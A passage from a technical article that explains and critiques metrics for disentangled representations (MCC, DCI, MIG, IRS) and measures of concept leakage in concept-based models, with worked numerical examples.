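The first arrow subtracts the smallest number in each row from every entry in that row, and the second does the same for columns. Any complete assignment uses exactly one entry from each row and column, so these subtractions lower every total by the same amount and don't change which assignment is best. In the last matrix, matching M₁ with position, M₂ with hue and M₃ with size gives a total shortfall of zero, which no assignment can beat. Larger tables may need more rounds of subtraction, but the algorithm never has to list every assignment. With ten dimensions and ten factors, there are already 3,628,800 of them.

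The *mean correlation coefficient*, or MCC, is the average correlation of the matched pairs, which here is (0.80 + 0.65 + 0.70)/3 = 0.72. *Structural Equation-VAE* (2025) reports the same quantity as "Permutation Alignment Accuracy". Mueller and colleagues instead define MCC using the best dimension for each concept, even if another concept has already used it. M₂ would then count for both size and hue, and the score would rise to 0.73.

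The best assignment can still include a poor match. M₂ is named "hue" although it correlates more strongly with size, because the algorithm has to give every factor a dimension and the other two dimensions correlate with hue at only 0.25 and 0.10. A careful team would leave M₂ unnamed. When there are more dimensions than factors, one-to-one matching leaves the extra dimensions unnamed, even if they are harmless copies of size that could correctly share its name.

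### When the factors move together

A table of correlations depends on the dataset as well as on the network. Suppose that two factors have equal variances and that a dimension mixes them:

$$M = 0.6\,G_1 + 0.4\,G_2$$

If each factor has variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the correlations with M are

$$
\mathrm{corr}(M, G_1) = \frac{0.6 + 0.4\rho}{\sqrt{0.52 + 0.48\rho}}
\qquad
\mathrm{corr}(M, G_2) = \frac{0.4 + 0.6\rho}{\sqrt{0.52 + 0.48\rho}}
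$$

| Correlation between the factors | M with G₁ | M with G₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

With independent factors, M's correlation of 0.55 with G₂ clearly shows that M carries something besides G₁. When the factors have a correlation of 0.9, M looks like an almost perfect copy of G₁ and nearly as good a copy of G₂, even though the network hasn't changed. If a second dimension holds the opposite mixture, 0.4G₁ + 0.6G₂, Hungarian matching assigns each dimension a name and the MCC is 0.98, though neither name properly fits either dimension.

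Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, prove a general version. When a representation mixes the factors linearly, its MCC approaches 1 as the correlation between the factors approaches 1. In their experiments, a mixing representation reached an MCC of 0.97. They also found 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA at major machine-learning conferences from 2020 to 2025. MCC was the most common score, and 25 of the papers relied on it.

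Interventions avoid the problem. Redrawing a sprite with G₁ one unit higher and everything else the same raises M by 0.6, and doing the same with G₂ raises it by 0.4. These increases don't depend on how strongly the factors are correlated in the original collection. *Transferring disentangled representations* (Dapueto, Noceti and Odone) builds its table from this kind of contrast, using pairs of images that differ in a single factor. Its score, OMES, needs no trained classifier, which removes one source of variation between evaluations. It does need the pairs, which are easy to render for sprites but hard to find among photographs.

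A team with only passive annotations can partly fix the problem by fitting M as a function of all the factors at once. With enough data, this recovers the weights 0.6 and 0.4 even at a correlation of 0.9, although the estimates are about 2.3 times less precise than with independent factors. The method fails completely at a correlation of 1. It also requires annotations for every factor that matters and the right kind of function.

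### Scores for mixing

The *DCI* scores measure disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, train one regressor for each factor to predict it from all the dimensions, and record in R_ij how important dimension i is for predicting factor j. For each dimension, they turn these importances into shares that add up to 1 over the K factors, then measure how spread out the shares are:

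$$
P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k} R_{ik}}
\qquad
D_i = 1 + \sum_{j} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}
$$

With two factors, a dimension whose shares are (0.9, 0.1) has

$$D_i = 1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 1 - 0.137 - 0.332 = 0.53$$

Shares of (1, 0) give a score of 1, and shares of (0.5, 0.5) give 0. Shares of (0.9, 0.1) give 0.53, which is a steep drop from 1 for a dimension that mostly tracks one factor.

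The score also depends on how many factors the team has listed, because that number is the base of the logarithm. If the team adds three factors unrelated to the dimension, the shares become (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0, 0) and the score rises to 0.80, although the mixing has not changed.

The overall disentanglement score averages the D_i, weighting each by its dimension's share of the total importance, so unused dimensions hardly count. *Completeness* applies the same calculation to the columns and is high when each factor depends on a single dimension. *Informativeness* is the error in predicting the factors. Naming depends mainly on disentanglement, because alignment allows several dimensions to encode one factor.

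The disentanglement score depends on whether the importance shares add up to 1 for each dimension or for each factor. Eastwood and Williams divide each weight by the total for its dimension, but the formula printed in the GlanceNets paper by Marconato and colleagues divides it by the total for its factor. Suppose one dimension is equally important for size and hue, and the only other dimension is dead. Eastwood and Williams's shares for the live dimension are (0.5, 0.5), which gives a disentanglement of 0. The other normalisation gives (1, 1), and since the logarithm of 1 is 0, the formula detects no mixing. Mueller and colleagues also describe importances that add up to 1 for each concept. If 100 features all contributed equally to four concepts, that convention would give each feature a disentanglement of 0.87, while the original definition would give 0. It is therefore worth checking which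 definition the code used before relying on a high DCI score.

The choice of regressor matters too. Eastwood and Williams tested four methods on images of a teapot with five independent factors: two viewing angles and three colour values. They computed disentanglement once with the lasso, a linear regression that pushes unneeded weights to zero, and once with random forests, which average many decision trees:

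| Method | Lasso | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| β-VAE (a VAE with a stronger penalty) | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| InfoGAN (an image generator trained against a critic) | 0.75 | 0.91 |

InfoGAN's lead over the β-VAE shrinks from 0.09 to 0.01. On informativeness, InfoGAN has the lowest prediction error with the lasso, but the VAE has the lowest with random forests. This is partly because one of the viewing angles covers a full circle, and the networks tended to spread it over several dimensions that resembled sines and cosines, which a linear regressor cannot turn back into an angle. But a random forest can also learn to predict a factor from a badly scrambled dimension, so a high score with forests is evidence about D1 but very little evidence about D2.

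The *mutual information gap*, or MIG, starts from the factors. For each one, it takes the two dimensions that carry the most information about it and measures how far the best is ahead of the runner-up. In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026), the gap is divided by the factor's entropy H, which is the most information any dimension could carry about it, and averaged over the factors:

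$$
\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{I(M_{(1)}; G_i) - I(M_{(2)}; G_i)}{H(G_i)}
$$

Here M₍₁₎ and M₍₂₎ are the best dimension and the runner-up for factor i, and I is mutual information.

The *interventional robustness score*, or IRS, is Suter and colleagues' normalised form of EMPIDA. It compares the worst shift in a dimension while its factor is held fixed with the worst shift when nothing is:

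$$
\mathrm{IRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{average worst shift with the factor fixed}}{\text{worst shift with nothing fixed}}
$$

If size s and hue h are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the earlier dimension 0.6s + 0.4h can move at most 0.5 from its average. With size fixed, it can move at most 0.2 from its average at that size, so the IRS for size is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. The IRS for hue is 0.4.

*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* recommends IRS for measuring D1 and lists MIG among the alternatives. The recommendation of MIG seems mistaken. Suppose half the sprites are hearts (a = 1) and, independently, half have an outline (b = 1):

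| Representation | DCI disentanglement | MIG | MCC | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (a, a, b) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (2a + b, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.67 for the live dimension |

In the bottom row, one dimension encodes both factors, and each of its four values (0, 1, 2 and 3) corresponds to one combination of shape and outline. This clearly violates D1, but MIG is perfect because that dimension carries all the information about each factor and the dead dimension carries none. In the middle row, every dimension can be named correctly, but MIG falls to 0.5 because the two copies of "heart" carry equal information. MIG measures whether each factor has one dominant dimension, which is closer to completeness than to D1.

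### Scores for simplicity

Most of these scores give little information about D2. The dimension (s − 0.5)² has an IRS of 1 with size, although its value doesn't show whether a sprite is small or large. In GlanceNets, Marconato and colleagues therefore proposed measuring alignment with *linear DCI*, which restricts the regressor to a weighted sum of the dimensions. When size is spread evenly, the best linear prediction of size from (s − 0.5)² is a constant, so the failure shows up as poor accuracy.

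The restriction is too tight for other dimensions. Let G be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and let M = G³, which always rises with G and so satisfies D2. A linear fit explains this share of the variance:

$$
\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G, G^3)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(G)\,\mathrm{Var}(G^3)} = \frac{(3/40)^2}{(1/12)(9/112)} = 0.84
$$

*Spearman's rank correlation*, which replaces each value with its rank before computing a correlation, is exactly 1. The curve accounts for all of the missing 16 per cent and affects only the accuracy part of linear DCI. If hue has its own independent dimension, the regressor for size gives that dimension no weight, so the disentanglement part is still 1.

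The linear score is sometimes more useful to a person reading the dimension. The dimension s²⁰ also has a rank correlation of 1, even though it barely changes over most of the range of sizes. The linear score reveals this problem, because a linear fit explains only 25 per cent of the dimension's variance.

*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* acknowledges that linear DCI can miss aligned representations, but maintains that a perfect score guarantees alignment. The guarantee holds when there are as many dimensions as factors. With extra dimensions it can fail. Take three dimensions, all scaled to run from 0 to 1:

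$$
M_1 = \frac{s + h}{2} \qquad M_2 = \frac{s - h + 1}{2} \qquad M_3 = h
$$

Size equals M₁ + M₂ − 0.5, and hue equals M₃. Other formulas would also work, but they need larger weights, which the lasso penalizes. So the size regressor uses only M₁ and M₂, the hue regressor uses only M₃, and their predictions become exact as the penalty approaches zero. Linear DCI therefore gives a perfect score. But changing a sprite's hue moves both M₁ and M₂, so neither can be called "size". Linear DCI doesn't detect these errors because they cancel in the sum that the size regressor uses. An intervention on hue does reveal them, and M₁ has an IRS of only 0.5 with size.

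The article's preferred alternative is to measure the two conditions separately. IRS, or another score for mixing, comes first, and the team uses it to decide which dimension tracks which factor. The score for simplicity then comes from interventions. We set factor i to a value g, then to another value g′, while leaving the other factors alone, and record two distances:

$$
|g - g'|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big\lVert \mathbb{E}[M_J \mid do(G_i \leftarrow g)] - \mathbb{E}[M_J \mid do(G_i \leftarrow g')] \big\rVert^2
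$$

We repeat this for many pairs of values and compute the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. The correlation is high when bigger changes in the factor produce bigger changes in the average representation.

This isn't quite a test of D2, because a dimension that never changes direction can still put some distances in the wrong order. With G³, going from 0 to 0.5 moves the reading by 0.125, while the shorter step from 0.6 to 1 moves it by 0.78. Over five evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, the rank correlation between distances is 0.71 for G³, compared with about −0.05 for (G − 0.5)². The measure separates a usable dimension from a useless one, but it reaches 1 only when larger distances between factor values always produce larger distances between readings. To check D2 as the article defines it, a team can compare the ranks of the average readings directly with those of the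 factor values. Unlike that check, the distance version works when several dimensions carry one factor, as with a sine and cosine, though an angle would also need a distance that treats 359° and 1° as close.

### How many examples a match needs

The article uses a counting argument to show why matching is easier when the representation is aligned. The argument concerns post-hoc explainers, which must learn to translate a network's representation into a person's concepts. Suppose there are ℓ independent yes-or-no concepts, and the representation encodes exactly the same information, without noise, in ℓ bits.

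With two concepts, "heart" and "outline", the representation can be 00, 01, 10 or 11. If the map from concepts to representation is an arbitrary bijection, meaning that it can pair each combination of concepts with any distinct pattern, there are 4! = 24 possible maps. If we learn that a plain heart gives 01, we still don't know which of the remaining patterns belongs to an outlined heart. In general, ℓ concepts have 2^ℓ combinations, and we have to see a labelled example of all but one, since the last pattern follows by elimination. For ten concepts, that is 1,023 labelled examples.

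If the representation is aligned, each concept controls one entry, and only the order and direction of the entries are unknown. Turning a square into a heart then flips a single entry, which must be the one for "heart". One intervention per concept is therefore enough.

The argument is informal, and both numbers depend on idealised conditions. The 1,024 is a worst case, because real networks rarely scramble concepts with no pattern, and a learner biased towards simple maps may succeed with far fewer examples. In the aligned case, five well-chosen labelled sprites could be enough instead of ten, if no two concepts have the same or exactly opposite yes/no patterns across the five. Noise increases the number needed. A block-aligned representation falls between the two cases. If the ten concepts form two blocks of five and the team knows which entries belong to which block, 32 examples can cover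 all the combinations within both blocks at once.

The exponential gap is still a good reason to separate factors during training. Without that separation, naming what the network has learned may require many times as many labels as were saved in training.

### Do the scores agree?

Locatello and colleagues compared six scores across their thousands of models. Five of the six agreed fairly well on dSprites but only mildly on more realistic images. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) applied five scores to a handful of models on Shapes3D. DCI and a score based on majority votes ranked different models first, though with only three training runs per model, some of this disagreement could be chance.

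The results of Nelson and colleagues show a disagreement between scores that has a clearer explanation. They used InfoMEC, a set of three scores built partly to avoid DCI's dependence on regressor settings. Their autoencoder with ICA had higher average modularity than the β-TCVAE, a VAE variant that penalises dependence between dimensions (0.65 against 0.58). But it scored lower on *compactness*, which is high when each factor occupies only one dimension (0.40 against 0.59). Modularity matters more for naming, since a factor spread over several unmixed dimensions is only an inconvenience.

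Different scores can also disagree sharply about one simple representation. Take the pair (0.6s + 0.4h, 0.4s + 0.6h) once more, with size and hue each spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Score | Independent factors | Factors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| MCC | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| DCI disentanglement, linear without a penalty | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IRS | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| R² | 1 | 1 |

R² is the share of variance in the factors that a linear regression on the whole representation can explain. It is 1 here, whatever the correlation, because size equals 3M₁ − 2M₂ and hue equals 3M₂ − 2M₁. DCI is close to 0 because those weights are so similar in magnitude.

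Joshi and colleagues designed four tests to find out when such scores mislead. They wrote down representations by hand instead of training networks, so that any error had to come from the score:

- *Correlated factors.* A score should depend on the representation and not on how the factors happen to be correlated. MCC fails, as above.
- *Missing factors.* A score should fall when the representation omits a factor that varies independently. MCC stayed at 1.0 even when only one factor out of ten was left, because it averages over matched pairs only.
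- *Extra dimensions.* A score should not change just because the representation has more dimensions than there are factors. For linear mixtures, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with ten. For factors spread over several dimensions without any mixing, MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as the number of dimensions grew.
- *Pure noise.* Random numbers should score about 0. In one setting with twice as many samples as dimensions, MCC gave them 0.83.

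No score passed all four. R² remained reliable with correlated factors and with pure noise, and the paper's checklist recommends it when factors are correlated. It is useful for checking whether a representation contains the information, but not for matching dimensions to names, because any invertible linear mixture of the factors gets a perfect R².

For pure noise, the paper warns against MCC whenever the number of dimensions m exceeds a tenth of the number of samples n. But its own approximate lower bound for MCC is

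$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

which depends mostly on n. With 10 dimensions and 20 samples it is 0.48, while with 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 samples it is 0.08, although the ratio is the same. A safer habit, also on the checklist, is to score a random representation of the same size on the same number of samples and report the result next to the real one.

*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) argues that when factors cause or determine one another, neither a high R² nor a high MCC shows that the representation has the expected structure. Suppose the temperature and colour of heated metal have a correlation of 0.95. A network that records only temperature explains all the variance in temperature and 90 per cent of the variance in colour, so its average R² is 0.95 even though it has no dimension for colour. The paper's own score, T-MEX, checks whether each dimension depends on the factors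 it should. Joshi and colleagues found that T-MEX fully passed none of their four tests.

Some factors are completely determined by others. In an electric circuit, voltage equals current times resistance, so a representation of current and resistance already contains the voltage. Joshi and colleagues found no score that accounts for this. In their study, every score that is sensitive to missing factors is also lower for such a representation, even though no information is missing. The study leaves out discrete factors and noisy representations, both of which are common in practice.

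Block alignment has no established score either. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* finds none of the existing metrics suitable for it, or for concepts that influence one another. Part of the problem looks easy to fix by adding together the importance columns for each block before computing DCI. If a dimension is equally important for horizontal and vertical position and irrelevant to size, its DCI shares are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and its disentanglement is 0.37. Combining the two position columns gives (1, 0) and a score of 1, which is correct if the name is "position". D2 is harder to score, because for blocks it requires that a person be able to predict the readings from the factors. None of the scores here involves a person, so a conformal map that nobody can understand could get the same score for mixing as a plain pair of coordinates.

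## Checking whether a named concept carries other information

Scores for mixing compare a dimension only with annotated factors. A dimension called "size" can do well on every such score and still carry information about something nobody annotated. One way to look for such information is to test the dimension on a task where it should be useless and see whether it does better than chance.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, ran this check on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network with two outputs, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and froze it. Then they trained a second network to decide from those two outputs alone whether a digit was odd or even. None of the digits in this second task was a 4 or a 5, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", and half the digits were odd. The second network was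 right 69 per cent of the time on new images, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the outputs had carried only the named concepts.

It could do this because each output is a probability that depends on how far the image lies from the network's boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the network might output 0.03 for the 9 and 0.0001 for the 0. Both count as "not a 4", but the difference helps tell the digits apart. In the experiment, the "4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' position along the direction in which they varied most, and that position was enough to predict odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy.

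The paper is unclear about the training data. It says that this data contained no 4s or 5s either, which, taken literally, would mean that the concept network was trained only on examples labelled "no". A later replication, described below, trained the concepts on 4s and 5s and found the same effect.

### Leakage as a gain in prediction

*Concept leakage* is information about one property in a dimension named after another. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* measures it as the advantage that the named dimensions M give to someone predicting a label Y that they should know nothing about. The label depends only on G_rest, the factors that M is not supposed to carry. Leakage, written Λ, is

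$$\Lambda = \max_q\, \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p_\theta(M \mid x)}\, q(y \mid m)\Big] \;-\; \max_r\, \mathbb{E}_y\big[\log r(y)\big]$$

The first term is the average log-probability that the best predictor q gives to the correct label when it can use M. The second is the same score for the best predictor r that cannot. Suppose the label is odd or even equally often, and we use logarithms to base 2. Without M, the best r gives each answer a probability of one half, which scores −1. A predictor that is right 69 per cent of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.69 scores −0.89. The leakage in the experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues was therefore at least 0.11 bits.

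The definition requires us to intervene on G_rest before measuring Λ. In the two illustrators' collection, for example, a dimension that detects only hearts predicts with 82 per cent accuracy whether a sprite is large. This isn't leakage, because the dimension contains only information about the concept it is named for. If we redraw every sprite at a randomly chosen size, the accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

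The article proves that Λ lies between two amounts of mutual information:

$$I(M, Y) \;\le\; \Lambda \;\le\; I(G_{\text{rest}}, Y)$$

The upper bound holds because an image can reveal the label only by revealing something about G_rest. The lower bound is the information a single reading of M carries about the label. The two bounds can be far apart when the network adds noise. Suppose the label is whether a sprite is in the top or bottom half of the picture, and a dimension called "size" indicates the correct half 75 per cent of the time, at random on each run. One reading carries 0.19 bits about the label. But the predictor in the definition averages its predictions over the network's noise, so it can give the correct half a probability of 0.75 on every image. This makes Λ equal to 0.58 bits, while the upper bound is 1 bit. Without such noise, Λ equals the lower bound.

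### Why aligned dimensions do not leak

In an aligned representation, each named dimension depends on one named factor and independent noise. The intervention makes G_rest independent of the named factors, and the label depends only on G_rest. The named dimensions are therefore independent of the label, so they don't help predict it and Λ is zero.

This proof uses only D1, the condition against mixing, so the dimension (s − 0.5)² doesn't leak, even though "size" isn't a sensible name for it. Block-aligned representations don't leak either, provided that G_rest is outside the blocks. If the label depends on a factor that has its own named dimension, the dimensions assigned to other factors still have zero leakage, according to a corollary in the article.

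The proof assumes that the named factors and G_rest don't cause one another. Heating a metal bar, for example, changes its colour, so a perfect colour dimension would help predict whether the bar is above 900 °C, even after an intervention on temperature. A leakage test on colour would give a false positive unless someone held the colour fixed while changing the temperature.

### Passing the test with hidden information

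The article also argues in the other direction, that leakage can be zero only if M contains no information about G_rest. This is wrong. The argument in the September preprint of *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* uses the *data-processing inequality*, which says that processing cannot add information. The label comes from G_rest, so M can't tell us more about the label than it tells us about G_rest:

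$$I(M, Y) \;\le\; I(M, G_{\text{rest}})$$

The preprint has this inequality the other way round, and so does the version published in November 2023.

For example, suppose two independent coin flips, a and b, determine a sprite's position: a sets top or bottom, and b sets left or right. G_rest is the pair (a, b), and the label is a. Suppose also that the dimension named "large" equals b, so it is 1 whenever the sprite is on the right. Knowing b doesn't help to guess a, so Λ is zero. But the dimension carries a full bit about the sprite's position and has nothing to do with its size.

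A concept that passes the test for one label may therefore still carry other information. Adding a test for left or right would catch this dimension, but separate tests for each property can still miss information about their combination. For example, a dimension that is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1 gives no information about either alone, but it narrows the four quarters of the picture to two. To rule this out, the test has to use the whole of G_rest as the label, so that the predictor must predict the exact quarter.

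Even that can miss a violation of D1. Let g, another independent coin flip, be 1 for a large sprite and 0 for a small one, and suppose that the dimension is 1 when exactly one of g and a is 1. The dimension alone carries no information about position, so Λ is zero for every label based on position. But if we keep the sprite large and move it from top to bottom, the dimension changes, which violates D1. The article treats "no information about G_rest" as equivalent to the condition that changing G_rest while the named factors are fixed leaves M unchanged, but this example satisfies only the first.

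We can detect the position information in this dimension by also giving the predictor the true size, because it can then infer the position from the dimension's value. The true size is unnecessary if the dimension already determines size perfectly and size is independent of position, since the predictor can then infer the size from the dimension. It therefore makes sense to check a concept's accuracy before testing it for leakage, although accuracy alone would not have detected the extra information in the digit experiment.

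### Outside the training range

Marconato and colleagues tested leakage in GlanceNets, their concept-based models with a decoder and a prototype for each class, on digits and sprites. For the digits, they trained the concepts "4" and "5" using only labelled images of those digits, then tried to separate odd from even among the other eight. For the sprites, they trained on images where shape, size and rotation varied but position stayed almost exactly at the centre. At test time, they moved the sprites away from the centre and tried to predict from the five learned dimensions (three for shape, one each for size and rotation) whether a sprite was near one particular corner.

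They scored leakage as 2 × |accuracy − ½|, so guessing gives 0 per cent and perfect accuracy gives 100 per cent:

| Model | Odd or even digits | Position of sprites |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without input rejection | 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet with input rejection | 2% | Negligible |

The 28 per cent for digits corresponds to an accuracy of 64 per cent. That is a little below the 69 per cent that Mahinpei and colleagues found, perhaps because Marconato and colleagues used a linear classifier for the second step. The 98 per cent for sprites corresponds to an accuracy of 99 per cent, from dimensions with names like "heart" and "size".

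GlanceNets were mostly better aligned than bottleneck models in the earlier comparison, but here, without rejection, they leaked slightly more on the digits and considerably more on the sprites. Marconato and colleagues conclude that alignment is not enough to prevent leakage. This is compatible with the later proof that aligned representations don't leak, because alignment inside the training range doesn't determine what happens outside it.

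Suppose a dimension equals

$$M = s + 0.5\,d$$

where s is the size of a sprite and d is its distance from the centre. If every training image has d = 0, the dimension equals size exactly. It satisfies D1 and D2, and any score computed on similar images will be perfect. Now move the sprites. A reading of 0.7 could come from a sprite of size 0.7 at the centre or one of size 0.4 at a distance of 0.6. The network hasn't changed, and the name was correct for every image that anyone had checked.

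More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because M = s and M = s + 0.5d agree on all of them. Marconato and colleagues argue that better labels can even make leakage worse when the factors that vary in training are statistically dependent on those that don't, because a representation that matches the first group more closely also conveys more about the second. That may be true of some information, but it can't be true of perfect concepts in the digit test, since a perfect "4" and a perfect "5" would both be 0 for every test image.

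### Refusing unfamiliar images

The low scores in the last row of the table come from *open-set recognition*, which tries to detect inputs unlike the training data. A GlanceNet runs two checks on every image, and rejects it if its representation is too far from every class prototype or if the decoder rebuilds it too poorly. In the paper's illustration, a 3 fails the first check and an 8 fails the second. Marconato and colleagues set the thresholds to accept 95 per cent of the training images.

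On the digit test, the model rejected about 85 per cent of the images. The researchers gave each rejected image a random label, and this affects the score a great deal. Random labels contribute no leakage on average, so

$$\text{overall leakage} = \text{share accepted} \times \text{leakage among accepted images}$$

If the accepted 15 per cent of images had leaked at the 30 per cent rate seen without rejection, the overall score would have been 0.15 × 30 = 4.5 per cent. Rejecting 85 per cent of the images at random would therefore have produced most of the improvement. The reported 2 per cent implies a leakage rate of roughly 13 per cent among the accepted images, though rounding makes this figure imprecise.

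More impressively, the model rejected 85 per cent of the unfamiliar digits with thresholds that would reject only about 5 per cent of the training images. On the sprites, it rejected nearly everything. This is useful to a team that expects unfamiliar inputs and can send them to a person. But rejecting inputs does not remove other information from the concepts. The dimension called "size" still responds to position when a sprite moves, even though the model does not use the reading.

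Rejection also can't prevent leakage on familiar images, since they pass both checks. If the learned "size" concept already depends on position across the training set, a GlanceNet will accept the images and report a mislabeled value.

### Two explanations of leakage

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez argued in 2022 that leakage comes from using continuous numbers for yes-or-no concepts. Their example, as *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* recounts it, is a model that distinguishes cats from dogs using only "tail" and "fur", which both animals usually have. If the "fur" value is 0.99 for cats and 0.97 for dogs, a person would correctly read both as "yes, fur", but a classifier could separate the animals perfectly with a threshold of 0.98. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) also links leakage to such "soft" labels.

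Marconato, Passerini and Teso instead attribute the extra information to a failure to separate factors. In the same example, changing the animal while keeping the fur changes the "fur" reading, which breaks D1. A continuous reading of exactly 0.98 for every furry animal would be harmless because it wouldn't vary with the animal.

The second explanation seems more general. Decimals let the network store extra information but don't force it to, and rounding doesn't always remove that information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless "hard" concepts, which record only which side of a random boundary an image falls on, captured a surprising amount about the digits. Ten yes-or-no readings can distinguish up to 1,024 kinds of image. The first explanation still helps a designer, because rounding a reading to 0 or 1 limits it to one bit.

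Training for accurate concepts doesn't discourage the extra information either. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes a *sufficient* representation, which contains everything about the variable of interest, from a *minimal* one, which contains nothing else. The "fur" reading above is sufficient but not minimal. Training on fur labels rewards a network for sufficiency, but hardly penalises it for carrying extra information once every reading is on the correct side of the threshold.

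A model is most likely to store extra information in its concepts when the list of concepts is incomplete and it learns the concepts and the task together. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. One model had dimensions for the signs of the first two numbers and none for the third. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The first two signs alone allow an AUC of at most 0.875, because the third sign decides the answer whenever the first two differ. The model reached 0.999. Each of its two dimensions predicted the missing sign with an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

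In the same experiment, a spare, unlabelled dimension added to capture whatever was missing did not reliably pick up the third sign, and it sometimes contained information about the first two. Dimensions forced to be uncorrelated can also still share information, as s and (s − 0.5)² do when sizes are spread evenly. Mahinpei and colleagues also tested *concept whitening*, which removes correlations and ties some dimensions to labelled concepts. They could still predict the digits 1, 2 and 3 from dimensions meant for other things.

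### Leakage scores from 2025 and 2026

Λ can only be used with a label that is unrelated to the named concepts. In most applications the label depends on them, so a leakage score has to separate the information a concept should carry from any other information it carries.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, do this by comparing each predicted concept ĉᵢ with its true value cᵢ. Their *concepts-task leakage* score (CTL) measures how much more the prediction reveals about the label:

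$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\Big\{0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\Big\}$$

Their *interconcept leakage* score (ICL) measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big\{0,\; S(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - S(c_i, c_j)\big\} \qquad\text{with}\qquad S(u, v) = \frac{I(u; v)}{\sqrt{H(u)\,H(v)}}$$

Here S is the information that two variables share, divided by the geometric mean of their entropies.

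Suppose half of all sprites are hearts and, independently, half have an outline, and that the label is "heart or outlined". The network's reading for "heart" is 0.9 for any heart, 0.4 for an outlined sprite of another shape and 0.1 for a plain one. With a threshold of 0.5, the reading always identifies hearts correctly. The true value of "heart" provides 38 per cent of the information needed to determine the label, but the reading provides all of it, because the label is "no" exactly when the reading is 0.1. CTL for "heart" is therefore 0.62. If the "outline" reading is perfect, ICL is 0.41, because the "heart" reading also carries information about outlines. Parisini and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained models on a task with this "or" rule and gave the concept labels little weight.

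Leakage can cause harm when a person corrects a concept. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, with tumour grade as one of its concepts. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the listed concepts don't cover, so the model may learn to store that information in the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also erase the information about spread and change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to grade.

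The researchers used this effect to check their scores. They replaced every predicted concept with its true value and recorded how far the model's accuracy fell below that of a predictor trained on the true concepts. Two models trained on 3dshapes, a set of simple rendered scenes, both had concept and label accuracies of 1.000. When given the true concepts, the first model matched the predictor, while the second, which was trained with a tenth as much weight on its concept labels, fell 67 percentage points below it.

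Across eight datasets, including photographs of birds and images of skin lesions, CTL's correlation with this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and ICL's from 0.41 to 0.86. The correlation for an older measure, the oracle impurity score, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. That score also gave positive values to models with hard concepts, in which Parisini and colleagues expect no leakage. The result with random hard concepts is a reason to be careful with that expectation. The predictor in their hard models learns from true concepts and never sees the network's readings, so it can't learn to exploit anything hidden in them, but someone else with access to the readings might.

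Putting more weight on the concept labels reduced leakage, but never to zero, and the minimum depended on the type of model. With very large weights, the models began to learn the task badly, and leakage sometimes rose again.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, give the predictor the true concepts and ask what the predicted ones add:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

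They estimate the two entropies with two classifiers, one that sees only the true concepts and one that sees both. If the classifiers' errors don't match, the difference can be negative, which is impossible for real information. On synthetic data, the estimates generally changed in the right direction as the researchers varied the amount of leakage. XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, was the steadiest classifier, while random forests often gave negative values and barely responded to leakage. All of this evidence is synthetic, so it is hard to say how well the measure would work on photographs.

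The two approaches detect different things, as three invented cases show:

| Label | Reading under test | CTL | Information added to the true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart or outlined | "Heart" also hints at the outline, as above | 0.62 | 0 |
| Size and vertical half, as four classes | "Large" actually reports the vertical half | 0 | 1 bit |
| Vertical half only | "Large" actually reports the horizontal half | 0 | 0 |

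In the first row, the true concepts already determine the label, so the measure by Makonnen and colleagues detects no extra information, even though the reading mixes two concepts. In the second row, "large" is the only named concept. Its reading has lost all its information about size and gained an equal amount about position, which CTL doesn't detect because it compares only the totals. Checking the concept's accuracy would reveal this error, so a team should report accuracy alongside CTL. The last row repeats the earlier counterexample. Neither score can detect extra information that is unrelated to the label, so someone has to move the sprite and check whether the reading changes.

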